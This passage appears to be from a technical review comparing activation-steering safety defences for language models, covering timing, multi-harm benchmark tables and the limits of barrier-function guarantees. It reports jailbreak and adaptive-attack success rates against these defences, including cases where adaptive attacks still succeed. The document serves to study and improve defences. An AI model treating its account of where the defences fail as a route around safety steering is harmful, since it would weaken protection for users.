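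Top-2's timings support this. It computes two gradients in about 1.25 ms, whether it chooses them from four barriers or from sixty. At that rate, sixty gradients would take about 38 ms, and the whole program about 71 ms instead of 275 (own calculation). With sixty barriers, the program actually takes 4 ms per gradient, close to the roughly 5 ms that LSE appears to take for one backward pass through all sixty networks. The code may be running through every network each time it computes the gradient of one. If so, much of LSE's advantage with many barriers comes from the implementation, though LSE would still be faster because it doesn't use a solver.

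Top-2's times range from 7 to 31 ms across the full series, with no steady trend. Its final step averages between 5 and 26 ms, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 ms. Those figures fit a step that takes either almost no time or about 30 ms, with the average depending on how often it is slow (own calculation). A formula with four cases should not take 30 ms, so the slow steps may call a general-purpose solver. A cleaner implementation could make Top-2 much faster.

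The barriers in this series also appear to be smaller than BarrierSteer's default ones. With four default barriers, LSE takes 2.40 ms per token instead of 1.27 ms. If larger barriers scale the same way, fourteen default ones would take about 5 ms (own estimate). Those fourteen would have 83 million parameters, about 5% as many as Qwen2-1.5B.

Users notice the time for a whole response more than the time for one correction. Tran and colleagues timed whole responses from Qwen2-1.5B to HarmBench's plainly worded harmful requests. Generation took 35.27 seconds without steering, 39.44 seconds with LSE (12% longer) and 102.05 seconds with SaP (189% longer). They did not time whole responses under Top-2 or the quadratic program.

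Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer is 58 to 79 times faster than SaP per steered token. Over whole responses, SaP adds only 16 times as much time as LSE (own calculation). One possible reason for the smaller gap is that the two methods steer different numbers of tokens. Another is that LSE checks the barriers and computes the merged gradient together, so it probably adds most of its computing time at every token, including those it doesn't steer. SaP runs its slow optimisation only when it detects a violation. Violations should be rarer on harmless requests, so SaP's disadvantage would shrink there, while LSE's overhead would stay close to 12%.

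## How else can safety corrections for several harms be combined?

BarrierSteer derives its correction from conditions that the hidden state should meet. Most other steering methods give each category of harm a direction, a score or both, and combine these into one change without checking any condition. Researchers developed several of these methods to control style or personality, so some of the evidence is about traits such as conciseness or sycophancy rather than harms.

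### Adding fixed vectors

The simplest method gives each category its own steering vector vₖ and adds them all to the hidden state, each with a fixed coefficient cₖ:

h′ = h + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K

An early study, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), tested adding vectors for several behaviours. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) quotes its conclusion that this was "largely unsuccessful".

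*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured two causes in Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors differ in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest can dominate the sum. They also point partly in the same or opposite directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic".

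Scaling every vector to length 1 solves only the first problem. If a developer adds two such vectors with equal coefficients, each trait receives a push of 1 from its own vector plus the other vector's contribution. Each trait's total push is 0.55 when the traits are "concise" and "expert", but 1.46 when they are "casual" and "empathetic" (own calculation). Without scaling, adding a vector 2.8 times as long as another, with a cosine of −0.45 between them, would change the push on the shorter vector's trait from 1 to −0.26, steering the model away from a trait the sum was meant to strengthen.

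The effect on the text also weakens as traits are added. Ghasemi and colleagues had a judge model rate from 0 to 10 how strongly responses showed the target traits. Summed vectors raised the average rating by 1.26 points for one trait, 0.74 for two and 0.41 for three (own calculation from the published ratings). Vectors for different harms may interfere with each other less, because many push the model towards the same behaviour, refusal.

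### How CAM-Steer combines seven harms

Wang and colleagues designed CAM-Steer for prompts that involve several harms at once, such as a request for help with identity theft, which involves both privacy and fraud. Their version covers seven categories: hate, drugs, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

For each category k, they average the last-token hidden states of 200 unsafe prompts. They do the same for 200 safe prompts, which all categories share. They then scale each average to length 1, giving an unsafe reference uₖ for each category and a single safe reference s. The category's direction dₖ, also of length 1, points from the unsafe average to the safe one.

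When a new prompt arrives, CAM-Steer scales its hidden state h to length 1, giving z, and compares z with the references:

mₖ = z · uₖ − z · s

A higher margin mₖ means the prompt looks more like category k and less like safe text. Calibration converts the margin into a risk score wₖ between 0 and 1. The score is 0 up to the 95th percentile of margins for held-out safe prompts, then rises linearly to 1 at the median margin for the category's unsafe prompts. About 5% of safe prompts therefore score above 0 in any one category, and half of the category's unsafe prompts score 1.

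The risk scores determine the direction of the change. CAM-Steer removes the part of each dₖ that lies along z, rescales the rest to length 1 to get gₖ, and adds the results:

q = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

It then rotates the hidden state towards q by an angle θ:

θ = max(w₁, …, w₇) × (Σ wₖφₖ / Σ wₖ)

h′ = |h| (cos θ · z + sin θ · q/|q|)

Here φₖ is the largest rotation allowed for category k. The rotation doesn't change the length of the hidden state, and CAM-Steer applies it only once, at one layer, to the last token of the prompt.

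CAM-Steer averages over categories to choose the direction, so every relevant category influences it. It uses the highest category score to set the strength, so several low scores don't weaken the response to one high score. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest rotation is 37.5° for financial crime and 22.5° for privacy. If a prompt scores 1 for financial crime and 0.5 for privacy, the rotation is 32.5°. If both scores are half as high, the direction stays the same and the rotation falls to 16.25° (own calculation).

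Directions can still cancel. If two categories have equal scores and their directions are 120° apart, CAM-Steer moves the state only half as far along each direction as it would for that category alone (own calculation). In this case, the quadratic program doubles the length of its correction so that both conditions hold.

The trigger is an any-alarm rule, so a rotation starts if any category's score is above zero. If each of seven categories had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, 30% of safe prompts would trigger a rotation (own calculation). On six benchmarks of ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, the measured false-alarm rate was zero for Qwen3-8B, 3.78% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.17% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's benchmark scores did not fall, because most of its false alarms caused only small rotations.

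A false alarm with a high score could do more damage on Qwen3-8B, where the largest rotations are 120° to 150°. A 150° rotation nearly reverses the hidden state. Wang and colleagues chose the angles that stopped the most harmful responses on held-out prompts and set no limit on refusals of harmless prompts.

### What CAM-Steer achieves on single categories

The main test used 200 prompts per category from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response was safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average defence success rate (the share of responses judged safe) was 72.43% without steering, 87.14% with one fixed vector and 92.71% with CAM-Steer.

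The fixed vector also caused more refusals of harmless prompts. On 200 such prompts from XSTest, Llama answered 94.5% without steering, 85.0% with the fixed vector and 96.0% with CAM-Steer. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, did best at 99.0%, but its defence success rate was only 77.14%.

CAM-Steer's lead is smaller on models that are already safer. On Gemma-2-9B, it reached 97.50%, compared with 97.29% for AdaSteer, a method that adjusts steering strength for each prompt. The difference is three prompts out of 1,400 (own calculation).

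Wang and colleagues also replaced parts of the method one at a time. Using only the direction of the highest-scoring category lowered defence success by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points across the three models, weighting all seven directions equally lowered it by 1.3 to 2.6, and replacing the variable angle with a fixed one lowered it by 1.0 to 4.8. The small loss from using a single direction suggests that the seven directions overlap considerably. If so, a developer would gain less from combining them carefully than from steering each prompt by the right amount.

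The case for rotating instead of adding is weaker. On Llama, an addition that moved the hidden state as far as the rotation scored 90.36%, only 2.4 points below CAM-Steer. A second addition scored 83.55%, although at Llama's angles it moves the state at most 8% less (own calculation). A gap of almost seven points between such similar additions is hard to explain, so the lower score is weak evidence that rotation helps.

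### Learned gates, shared gradients and joint rotations

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, keep the sum of vectors but learn when to apply each one. Their method, MAT-Steer, gives attribute k a steering vector vₖ and a gate, which is a small classifier with an output between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + Σ σ(aₖ · h + cₖ) vₖ

The sigmoid function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights aₖ and the offset cₖ. MAT-Steer then rescales h′ to the original length of h. It trains all gates and vectors together to make the steered hidden states of undesirable examples resemble the unsteered states of desirable ones. Penalties keep the gates nearly closed on desirable examples, limit how many open on undesirable ones, and push the vectors towards right angles to each other.

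MAT-Steer used one set of gates and vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 49.91% to 61.94%, and its accuracy on the toxicity and bias tests by about nine points each. Removing the penalty that keeps the vectors at right angles lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.3 points, and removing the penalty that protects desirable examples from steering lowered it by 4.6 points. On this test, at least, unnecessary steering did more harm than overlap between the vectors.

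Simpler vectors may achieve similar gains. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports an improvement of about 10 points over its unsteered model on the same three datasets. The gains are only roughly comparable, because that model already scored 89.0% on the toxicity test, while the one Nguyen and colleagues used started at 48.1%.

K-Steering, the method of Oozeer and colleagues, has no stored vectors. It trains one neural network to recognise all the attributes in the hidden state, then moves the state along the gradient that raises the network's scores for the wanted attributes and lowers those for unwanted ones:

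h′ = h + α ∇(average wanted score − average unwanted score)

K-Steering gives every wanted attribute equal weight, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The LSE merge does the same when κ is very small. But K-Steering does not push harder when an attribute is far from its target. The developer sets α for each combination of attributes, and the method steers every input.

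In a test on Mistral-7B, a separate classifier estimated the probability of each wanted tone from the model's hidden states. K-Steering raised the average probability by 0.46 for one tone and 0.07 for three, compared with 0.24 and 0.03 for averaged vectors. Part of the decline comes from the measure, because the probabilities for the six tones add up to one, which limits the average gain to 0.83 for one tone and 0.17 for three (own calculation). K-Steering did less well when a judge model rated the text, with averaged vectors doing better in three of the five comparisons with three attributes.

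ORBIT tries to prevent interference by steering all attributes within one shared subspace. Ghasemi and colleagues describe each attribute by two directions: the usual difference between averages, and the main direction in which individual examples vary around it. They combine the directions of all the attributes into one set of perpendicular axes. For each token, the method then proceeds as follows:

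1. It measures the hidden state's component along each attribute's main direction. A negative component opens that attribute's gate, by an amount equal to its size.
2. It adds the main directions, weighted by their gates, to obtain a target direction.
3. It turns the part of the hidden state that lies in the shared subspace to point at the target, keeping its length, and leaves the rest unchanged.

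The gates determine the target, but the rotation always goes all the way to it. Suppose the state's component along one attribute is −0.1 and the rest of the state in that attribute's plane has length 2. The rotation raises the component from −0.1 to about +2, even though the state was barely on the wrong side (own calculation). An optional extra push, however, grows with the gates.

With three personality traits on Llama-3.2-3B, the judge's average rating was 1.92 without steering, 2.33 with summed vectors and 3.75 with ORBIT. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that rotation works better because it preserves the hidden state's length, so they can apply it at every layer without the effects building up.

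*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to edit hidden states according to a text description, instead of combining directions. A single description states all the requirements, such as "Be concise and harmless". This method needs a large training set, about 270,000 examples in the paper, but the developer can then change the requirements by rewriting the description.

### Prompts that mix several harms

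Wang and colleagues also tested ten methods on BeaverTails prompts with labels for two to five of the seven harms. The table gives defence success rates in percent and lists ORBIT with and without its extra push. SafeSteer steers with the vector for a harm category and was given the true category labels, which no deployed system would have.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, 2 harms | 3 harms | 4 harms | 5 harms | Qwen3-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, all |
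|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 83.28 | 76.11 |
| One fixed vector | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 85.7 | 81.69 | 85.99 |
| SafeSteer | 85.5 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 87.26 | 72.45 |
| CAST | 84.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 85.35 | 58.92 |
| AdaSteer | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 89.3 | 85.03 | 73.89 |
| AlphaSteer | 82.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 83.60 | 72.93 |
| MAT-Steer | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 84.55 | 75.16 |
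| K-Steering | 79.5 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 78.18 | 84.08 |
| ORBIT, rotation only | 81.5 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 82.48 | 78.82 |
| ORBIT, with extra push | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 82.17 | 78.03 |
| CAM-Steer | 86.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 88.85 | 87.74 |

On Qwen3-8B, the fixed vector, K-Steering and both versions of ORBIT made the model less safe overall than no steering. K-Steering's drop of 17.9 points at five harms amounts to only five prompts, because that group has 28. Its drop at four harms is better evidence because it amounts to 15 prompts out of 200 (own calculation). Some of these failures may be broken text instead of harmful advice. In one published example on Llama, K-Steering produced only a malformed web link, which Wang and colleagues counted as a failure.

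Every method except CAM-Steer had the opposite effect on Llama. The four that made Qwen less safe made Llama safer, and the five that made Qwen safer made Llama less safe. CAM-Steer made both models safer. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another, even one of similar size.

However, CAM-Steer's margins are modest. It stopped 10 more of the 628 prompts than SafeSteer on Qwen, and 11 more than the fixed vector on Llama (own calculation). When Wang and colleagues rebuilt its directions from two other random samples, CAM-Steer scored 87.26% and 85.99% on Llama, where the fixed vector also scored 85.99%. On mixed prompts, CAM-Steer's clearest advantage over the fixed vector on Llama is therefore that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

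Calibration may explain part of the difference between CAM-Steer and ORBIT. ORBIT opens a gate whenever a component is negative, but nothing ensures that zero separates safe from unsafe hidden states. Repeating the test with calibrated boundaries for ORBIT would show how much calibration matters.

### How these methods compare with barriers

The table compares the methods with two versions of BarrierSteer on three practical points.

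| Method | Can a developer add a category without retraining the rest? | Does it enforce each category's condition? | Does it set the strength for each input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Yes, but the coefficients may need retuning | No | No |
| CAM-Steer | Yes | No | Yes, once per prompt |
| MAT-Steer | No | No | Yes, at each token |
| K-Steering | No | No | Partly: the gradient varies, but α is fixed |
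| ORBIT | Yes | No | Partly: the gates vary, but each turn is complete |
| BarrierSteer, quadratic program | Yes | Yes, to a first approximation | Yes, at each token |
| BarrierSteer, LSE merge | Yes, but κ may need retuning | No, only a weighted average | Yes, at each token |

CAM-Steer needs particularly little data to add a new category. On Qwen3-8B, directions built from 10 examples per category worked as well as those built from 200, though calibration still used 50 unsafe prompts per category and a shared set of 200 safe ones. K-Steering can switch between any of the attributes its classifier was trained on, but adding a new attribute requires retraining the classifier.

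Of the methods in the table, only the quadratic program requires every category's condition to hold. CAM-Steer doesn't check, after rotating the state, whether the privacy score has fallen or whether a correction for fraud has raised it. The lack of a check matters most when directions conflict. If harm directions overlap as much as CAM-Steer's ablations suggest, an average that doesn't enforce each condition may often be good enough. BarrierSteer's results suggest otherwise, since its Top-2 rule left far more harmful responses than the full quadratic program did.

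CAM-Steer also checks only the prompt, while BarrierSteer checks every token. CAM-Steer therefore can't correct a response that turns harmful after a prompt that looked harmless. Its single rotation added no measurable delay to a 128-token response, whereas BarrierSteer's LSE merge increased generation time by 12% in a different test.

None of these studies tests its method against BarrierSteer, so it is not known which approach protects better. Their published scores can't be compared directly because the models, prompts and judges differ. Wang and colleagues did test 700 jailbreak prompts, which are closer to BarrierSteer's HarmBench attacks than ordinary harmful requests are. With a separate direction for each of seven attack types, CAM-Steer raised Qwen3-8B's defence success rate from 76.14% to 82.00%. A direct comparison would need to use the same model, attacks and harm categories for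 both methods, and also measure refusals of harmless prompts.

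## Does satisfying the combined barrier guarantee safe text?

Satisfying the combined barrier does not guarantee safe text. BarrierSteer's theorem about the combined barrier applies to hidden states in a simplified model of generation, and Tran and colleagues say explicitly that it gives no worst-case guarantee about text. The abstract of *BarrierSteer* posted by the ICLR conference calls for safety mechanisms "supported by rigorous theoretical guarantees", but the full paper calls only for "theoretically grounded" ones, and its guarantees depend on the barriers capturing the intended safety property.

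### What the theorem proves

According to Theorem 1, the safe set of the LSE-merged barrier, where B ≥ 0, is "locally forward invariant", meaning that a state inside the set stays inside and a state outside approaches it exponentially.

1. B never exceeds the lowest individual barrier, so B ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied.
2. The correction formula gives a movement u with ∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0, because it is the exact solution of a quadratic program with that condition.
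3. If the hidden state moves continuously with velocity u, B changes at the rate ∇B · u, so dB/dt ≥ −αB. A standard result on differential inequalities, the comparison lemma, then gives B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−αt).

If each token takes one unit of time, then at each token a positive B keeps at least e^(−α) of its value, and a negative B shrinks to at most e^(−α) of its size. At α = 0.01, a violation is guaranteed to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take about 69 tokens. At α = 0.1, it could take about seven (own calculation). The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so even this idealised model does not guarantee that a violating state ever enters the safe set.

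The invariance claim also barely applies to the published algorithm, which does not modify states with B ≥ 0. Outside the safe set, B can rise while an individual barrier falls, as barrier 3 did in the earlier LSE example at κ = 1. Tran and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to prefer LSE, but the same argument gives a stronger result for the full quadratic program, because there it covers each barrier separately (own analysis).

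### One step per token is not continuous motion

The comparison lemma requires the condition to hold at every instant, with u recomputed as the state changes, but BarrierSteer computes u once and applies it in a single step. Suppose a linear barrier has value 1 and α = 1. The condition then permits a step that lowers the barrier to 0, which is still safe but below the proof's lower bound of e^(−1), or about 0.37 (own calculation).

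Merging the barriers adds its own error. When the individual barriers are linear, B is concave, so the linear estimate B + ∇B · u is never below the true value. In the three-barrier example, the estimate puts B at exactly zero after the correction, but the actual value is −0.80 at κ = 100, −1.18 at κ = 1 and about −30 at κ = 0.01 (own calculation). At κ = 0.01, all three barriers still end well above zero, and B is negative only because of the offset.

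BarrierSteer's barriers are neural networks, which can curve either way. The matrix of second derivatives of B is the weighted average of the barriers' own matrices, minus κ times the weighted covariance of their gradients (own derivation). The covariance term can only lower B relative to the linear estimate, but the average can raise or lower it, so the estimate may be too high or too low for these barriers. For small steps, the error grows roughly with the square of the step's length.

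There is also a mismatch in where the step starts. BarrierSteer evaluates the barrier and its gradient at the current state hₜ, but adds the movement to the previous state hₜ₋₁. To first order, and assuming the gradient hardly changes between the two states, the result is:

B(hₜ₋₁ + u) ≈ B(hₜ₋₁) + ∇B(hₜ) · u

When a correction is active, the condition holds with equality, so ∇B(hₜ) · u = −αB(hₜ). Substituting this gives:

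B(hₜ₋₁ + u) ≈ B(hₜ₋₁) − αB(hₜ)

With a small α, the correction therefore mostly undoes the last token's effect on the barrier (own analysis). The table compares the formula's results for two cases with the theorem's bound, which depends only on the current value.

| Previous value | Current value | After correction, α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
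| −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.195 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Theorem's bound | −0.5 | −0.495 | −0.45 | −0.18 |

In both cases the correction does better than the theorem guarantees, and it returns the barrier to a positive value if the previous state was safe. This may explain why very small values of α work. At α = 0.001 the theorem allows 99.9% of a violation to remain, but the success rate of HarmBench's standard attacks fell from 23.89% to 0.20% on Qwen2-1.5B and from 19.50% to 3.12% on Gemma-2-9B. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because hidden states can change a lot from one token to the next.

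The corrections also do not build on one another as the proof's continuous path does. In a standard transformer, the layer-20 state for the next token depends on earlier layers and on the text so far. Editing layer 20 changes later layers and can thereby change which token the model picks, but the next layer-20 state does not start from the edited one (own analysis). If the model picks the same token as it would have without steering, the next layer-20 state is also the same. Tran and colleagues do not claim that their local model describes a whole response.

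### From hidden states to text

A state that satisfies every barrier can still lead to harmful text. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data, which prevent the barriers from certifying every state a model might reach, and to the later layers and the choice of tokens, which can turn an apparently safe state into an unsafe response. The earlier SaP experiment also showed this gap between safe states and safe text, since the more accurate classifier of hidden states produced the worse corrections.

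If no barrier detects a harmful state, the system does not correct it, whichever merge rule it uses. Adding a barrier helps only with states that the new barrier detects. Fourteen barriers may also miss the same harmful states, because they all take their input from layer 20 and are trained on one judge model's labels.

The same judge also scores the tests. If it labels some kind of harmful response as safe, the barriers learn to treat that kind as safe, and the tests count those responses as successes for the defence. A second judge, or human reviewers checking a sample of responses, could reveal such errors.

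### What the attack tests found

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer with nine attack methods from HarmBench on 80 harmful requests held out of training. These tests are static, meaning the attack does not adapt to the defence. The same nine methods supplied the training data, so the tests measure how well the barriers handle new requests but not new kinds of attack. They also tested an adaptive attack, absent from training, that optimised its prompts against the model while steering was active. The table gives success rates in percent.

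| Model | Static, undefended | Static, SaP | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |

Static attacks almost never succeed against BarrierSteer, but adaptive attacks still do on three of the four models. On Gemma, none of the static attacks worked but more than half of the adaptive ones did, so the static result is a poor predictor of the adaptive one. The best result was on Llama, where the adaptive success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% with hardly any increase in over-refusal.

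The 53.0% for Gemma may overstate how well the method works. Its standard deviation across runs is 23 points, and the six other values of α that Tran and colleagues tried gave between 64% and 73%, compared with 70% for the undefended model. A separate series that varied κ gave 54% to 58%. Removing a fixed direction from the hidden state lowered Gemma's rate to 32%, lower than with any BarrierSteer setting, but damaged the model's other abilities much more.

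On Qwen and Ministral, a larger α lowers the adaptive success rate further, to 2.7% and 7.3% respectively at α = 1. At that strength, both models also refuse most of the harmless requests in XSTest, so part of the reduction probably comes from refusing nearly everything that sounds dangerous.

Averages can hide a failed training run. For one attack method on Ministral, the mean success rate over five runs was 6.50%, with a standard deviation of 14.53. This is possible only if four runs were at zero and one was at 32.5% (own calculation). Although all five sets of barriers were trained on the same kind of data, one evidently had a large gap. The theorem applies equally to all five runs because it takes the learned barriers as given.

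The published results don't show how the successful adaptive attacks worked. If every barrier was positive, the classifiers misclassified harmful text as safe. If a barrier was still negative after the correction, the steering was too weak or in the wrong direction. Logging the barrier values during successful attacks would distinguish these cases, which need different fixes.

All these results come from the four jointly trained barriers, so nobody knows how well a combination of independent classifiers would resist an adaptive attacker.

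### What other barrier methods guarantee

Some of BarrierSteer's difficulties disappear if the barrier scores text instead of hidden states. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, run a text classifier b on the text x so far and on that text with each candidate token t added. They allow the token only if

b(x + t) ≥ γ b(x)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. This checks the actual next text, with no gradient and no linear estimate. If the text starts with a score of zero or above and every added token passes, the score can never become negative.

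The guarantee still depends on how accurate the classifier is. Miyaoka and Inoue used a sentiment classifier as a filter to make Llama 3 8B write positive text. They chose 50 openings that the unfiltered model had continued with text the classifier did not rate as positive. A separate judge, GPT-5-mini, rated how positive the results were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.242 without the filter and 0.363 at γ = 0.4, which is still low given that the text had satisfied the classifier at every token. At γ = 1, where the classifier's score may never fall, the average rose to 0.660. But the filter then rejected about 10,500 candidate tokens per text to produce at most 30 new ones, and the writing became less natural. The experiment did not include attacks or harmful requests.

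Miyaoka and Inoue suggest that developers could add a second filter, for readability, without changing the first. A token would then have to pass both filters, which enforces the overlap of the two safe sets exactly and needs no merge rule (own analysis). But with many filters, the search for an acceptable token could take a long time or fail, and every classifier has to run on each candidate.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) also steer hidden states in *ODESTEER*, but they replace the single large step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time. Their barrier is the logarithm of how many times more likely a hidden state is among desirable examples than among undesirable ones. They state that if steering always raises the barrier, the state will eventually enter the desirable region and stay there. They call this a simplified form of the control-theory result. It needs a further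 condition, because the barrier can keep rising and still level off below zero (own analysis). The method also stops after a set amount of steering, possibly before the state reaches the desirable region.

Their ablation suggests that step size matters less than barrier quality. On Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity score was 0.226 without steering, 0.185 with a method that uses a linear barrier, 0.123 with one step along the gradient of their non-linear barrier, and 0.116 with many steps. The other two models showed the same pattern. These tests measured ordinary toxicity with a single barrier, so they provide little evidence of how much small steps would help with several barriers under attack.

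*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu et al., 2026) claims "invariant safety at each turn of dialogue". Its barrier scores the course of the conversation and blocks user messages that it predicts would make the conversation unsafe. Blocking a message avoids the problem of finite steps, but the claim depends on the accuracy of those predictions. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, the barrier was trained on four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. Its predictions could therefore be wrong for a new kind of attack or a model that responds differently.

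*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) proves that some control of the first token alone can always meet the barrier condition, provided the barrier function satisfies mild assumptions. The proof treats the language model as a system that changes continuously, although real models compute in discrete steps. It also takes the barrier function as given, so someone must still supply one that correctly separates safe text from unsafe text.
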